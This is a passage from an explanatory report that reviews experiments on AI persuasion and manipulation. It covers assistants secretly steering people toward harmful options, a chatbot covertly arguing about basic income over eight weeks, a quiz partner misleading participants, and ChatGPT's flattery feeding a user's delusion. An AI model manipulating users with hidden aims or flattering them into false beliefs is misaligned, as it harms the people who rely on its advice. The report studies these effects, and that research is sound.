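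The result varied between models. A second model, DeepSeek v3, wasn't significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at misleading quiz takers.

An AI system may be more dangerous when people think it is on their side. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine financial and emotional problems, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. For each problem, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. Some assistants tried to help, while others secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option.

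In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time after talking to a manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28 and 36 per cent. In the emotional problems, people switched about 42 per cent of the time with a manipulative assistant and about 13 per cent with the helpful one. Most people who talked to a manipulative assistant thought it had been helpful. Giving an assistant a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective than giving it only a hidden aim.

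These effects are large, and they are a good example of co-option, since people wanted to make a good decision and trusted advice that seemed to help them do so. But the choices were hypothetical, so people had less reason to question the advice than they would if they were spending their own savings.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In the best test so far, hidden AI persuasion had little effect on political views, although hidden influence is often thought to be especially powerful because people can't guard against what they haven't noticed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to different versions for another eight weeks.

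One version argued against the participant's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could bring up the subject without arousing suspicion. The researchers chose this issue because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. Other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

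Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert version by 1, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The timing favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. But if 40 per cent of that effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments, the remaining effect would still be about four times as large as the covert effect.

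The main reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot said so little about basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention. When it brought the subject up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but their opinions changed no more.

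The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the covert arguments were also shorter than the open ones. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues had participants spend a whole conversation discussing social media with a chatbot, which in some cases had been secretly instructed to present it favourably. This shifted opinions by about 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topic was different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a good part of the covert chatbot's weakness in the first experiment came from having to be brief.

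An influencer who wants to hide an attempt to persuade has to mention the subject rarely and move on quickly, which leaves little room for the facts and replies that make conversations persuasive. Hiding only the motive is much less restrictive. The manipulative assistants in the imaginary shopping problems could discuss the decision for as long as people liked, because people had asked them for advice. This probably explains why persuasion with a hidden motive had a large effect in one experiment, while hidden attempts to persuade had almost none in the other.

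Even when the attempts were brief, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue more often would probably influence users more but also lose more of them.

A flickering pattern that overrode people's agency wouldn't need to make an argument, so it could be both hidden and strong. The experiment doesn't rule that out, but it doesn't support the belief that hidden influence is stronger than open influence. The subliminal messages that made this belief popular didn't work well either.

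### Delusions that develop in conversation with chatbots

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things while talking to chatbots. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory that threatened the security of the internet, and warned government agencies. He asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He then asked a different chatbot, which told him the discovery was almost certainly not real, and he stopped believing in it.

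Nobody knows how common such cases are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so OpenAI would expect to find many such users even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

The number of cases that chatbots cause is harder to estimate. In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed more than 4,000 readers about people close to them. He guessed that between 1 and 10 people in 100,000 developed a psychosis connected with AI each year, depending on how strictly he defined it. About 27 in 100,000 develop any psychotic disorder each year. His estimate is rough, because his readers aren't typical of the public and he relied on their judgement.

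These figures are hard to interpret because some users may already have been vulnerable. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend all night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom rather than a cause. It could also be both, if a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a strange idea makes a developing illness worse. Researchers would need to follow people from before they became ill to tell these possibilities apart. Cases like Brooks's suggest that people with no history of mental illness can also be affected, but a few striking cases can't show how often that happens.

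In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said it had given too much weight to users' immediate feedback. This suggests how such cases might arise without anyone intending them, since a system that learns to please people may agree with them when they are wrong.

Brooks's case looks like co-option, except that nobody had planned what the chatbot would make him do. He used his own reasoning throughout, and warning the authorities was sensible if the discovery was real. Once he had a good reason to doubt it, he changed his mind. Severe psychosis can leave someone unable to recognise such reasons, which is closer to a crash. Neither is an override, because nobody has shown that a chatbot can give a chosen person a chosen delusion and so determine what they do.

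### A shift in the average and control of one person

When a conversation shifts a vote by 21 percentage points, it doesn't follow that the AI controlled 21 people in every hundred. Researchers can't observe what the same person would have answered both with and without the conversation. Suppose $p$ is the share who would support a policy without it and $q$ is the larger share who support it afterwards. The share whose answer the conversation changed from opposition to support lies between

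$$q-p \quad\text{and}\quad \min(q,\,1-p).$$

If a conversation raises support from 30 to 51 per cent, at least 21 per cent of people became supporters. As many as 51 per cent might have, if all the original supporters stopped supporting it. In either case, the influencer couldn't choose who would change their mind, and those who did may have been persuaded by a good argument.

The quiz experiment is a better test of whether AI controlled anyone. People followed Claude 89 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Part of this gap exists because people already knew some of the answers, but if Claude had overridden their judgement, they would have followed it equally often in both cases.

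The table compares the main results by the report's four measures.

| Influence | Size | Share of people affected | Persistence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | About zero in general elections | Averages can't show | Early effects fade by election day | One candidate |
| Presidential adverts (Coppock and colleagues) | 0.7 points on voting intention, not distinguishable from zero | Similar in all groups compared | Measured straight after viewing | One candidate |
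| AI conversation, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 9.4 points out of 100 | Averages can't show | About 40% of the effect left after a month, for one model | One side of an issue |
| AI conversation, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points among those who replied later | 48% of initial opponents ended up in support | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | One side of an issue |
| AI fundraising (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence out of £1 | Averages can't show | Undetectable after about 4.5 months | One charity |
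| Misleading quiz partner (Liu and colleagues) | 15 points fewer correct answers | Varied widely between people | Weakened over ten questions | One of two answers |
| Assistant with a hidden aim (Sabour and colleagues) | About 25 to 34 points more harmful switches | Averages can't show | Not tested | A harmful option in an imaginary choice |
| Covert chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 1 point, not distinguishable from zero | 60% saw at least one mention | No build-up over eight weeks | One side of an issue |
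| Open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 21 points | At least 21% | Measured straight afterwards | One side of an issue |
| Delusions involving chatbots | Drastic | Very small | Weeks or longer in known cases | Nobody chose the belief |

AI won over 48 per cent of initial opponents, the strongest result for individuals, though some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Human persuaders won over 24 to 34 per cent, depending on the group. Even with AI, an attempt to persuade a particular opponent would have failed slightly more often than not, and people who come to agree with a policy may still do nothing about it.

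The measured effects on opinion fade within months, so a persuader who needed someone's help with a long plan would probably have to keep talking to that person, who could stop listening.
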